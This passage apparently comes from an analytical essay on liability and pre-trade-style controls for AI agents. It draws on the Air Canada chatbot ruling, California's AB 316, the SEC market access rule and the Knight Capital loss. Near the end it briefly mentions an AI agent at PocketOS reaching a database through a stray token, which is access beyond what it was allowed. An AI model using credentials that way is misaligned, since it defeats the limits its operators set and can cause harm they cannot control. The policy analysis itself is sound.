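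Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

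The sum was small, the decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that acts. If a shop's agent tells a customer by email that the shop owes her nothing for a lost parcel, the shop can hardly blame the agent. The tribunal did not consider whether a software supplier should repay Air Canada, so the case supports holding the adopting firm responsible to its customers but not requiring it to build every control.

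Under California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a lawsuit over an agent's harmful action, this rule could apply to the model provider, the agent vendor and the adopting firm.

AB 316 does not make all three pay damages. The person suing still has to prove her case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. A vendor could point out that its customer had issued a needlessly broad credential, and the customer could reply that the vendor had no confirmation step. The law removes a weak defense, but the court still has to decide the harder question of who should have prevented the error. The law also doesn't cancel liability caps in the contract between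 a vendor and its customer.

### The market access rule and Knight Capital

US securities regulators have already decided who should control software that can cause heavy losses faster than people can react. Brokers used to let some customers send orders directly to stock exchanges under the brokers' own identities, sometimes without checking the orders first. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended the unchecked access.

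The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach it. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have a price or size that looks wrong, or appear to duplicate earlier orders. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A narrow exception lets the broker assign some duties to a customer that is also a broker. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

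The SEC allowed brokers to use software from outside suppliers instead of writing their own, as long as the suppliers were independent of the customer and the broker controlled the settings. The rule therefore lets one company build a control and another operate it, as Nadella's proposal also does. It places the duty on the company whose identity is on the order. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is usually the adopting firm, which issues the credential.

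Such controls were inadequate at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, after the rule had taken effect, Knight began using new trading code that a technician had copied to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders triggered old code that could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough, so it kept sending orders to the market.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million. No human reviewer approving orders could have kept up, but a limit on the running total could have stopped the orders early. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders.

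Detection and repair also failed. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too. Exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, so Knight bore the rest of the loss.

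The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Knight had a strong financial reason and a legal duty to prevent the error but still left a basic limit unconnected, which is a reason to doubt that liability alone produces good controls.

The comparison between stock trading and AI agents is weakest on recognising errors. Every stock order has a price and a quantity, and a program can check both against a limit in a fraction of a second. A limit on total refunds could stop an agent from paying out $50,000 in a morning, but it would not catch a single $60 refund for a parcel that staff had already replaced.

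Brokers can also enforce a check more easily. They hold licences, must have capital, and employ compliance staff, and their customers' orders must go through them to reach an exchange. An AI agent may have several routes to a database, and the agent at PocketOS used a stray token. A duty of "direct and exclusive control" would also be a heavy burden for the owner of a small shop.

A similar rule might work for agents' payments and bulk deletions, where a program can count the money or records before anything happens. Regulators could apply the rule to the payment company or cloud host, since every such request must pass through one of them, whichever agent sends it. That company could enforce a limit set by its customer, but the customer would still have to judge whether each refund was right.
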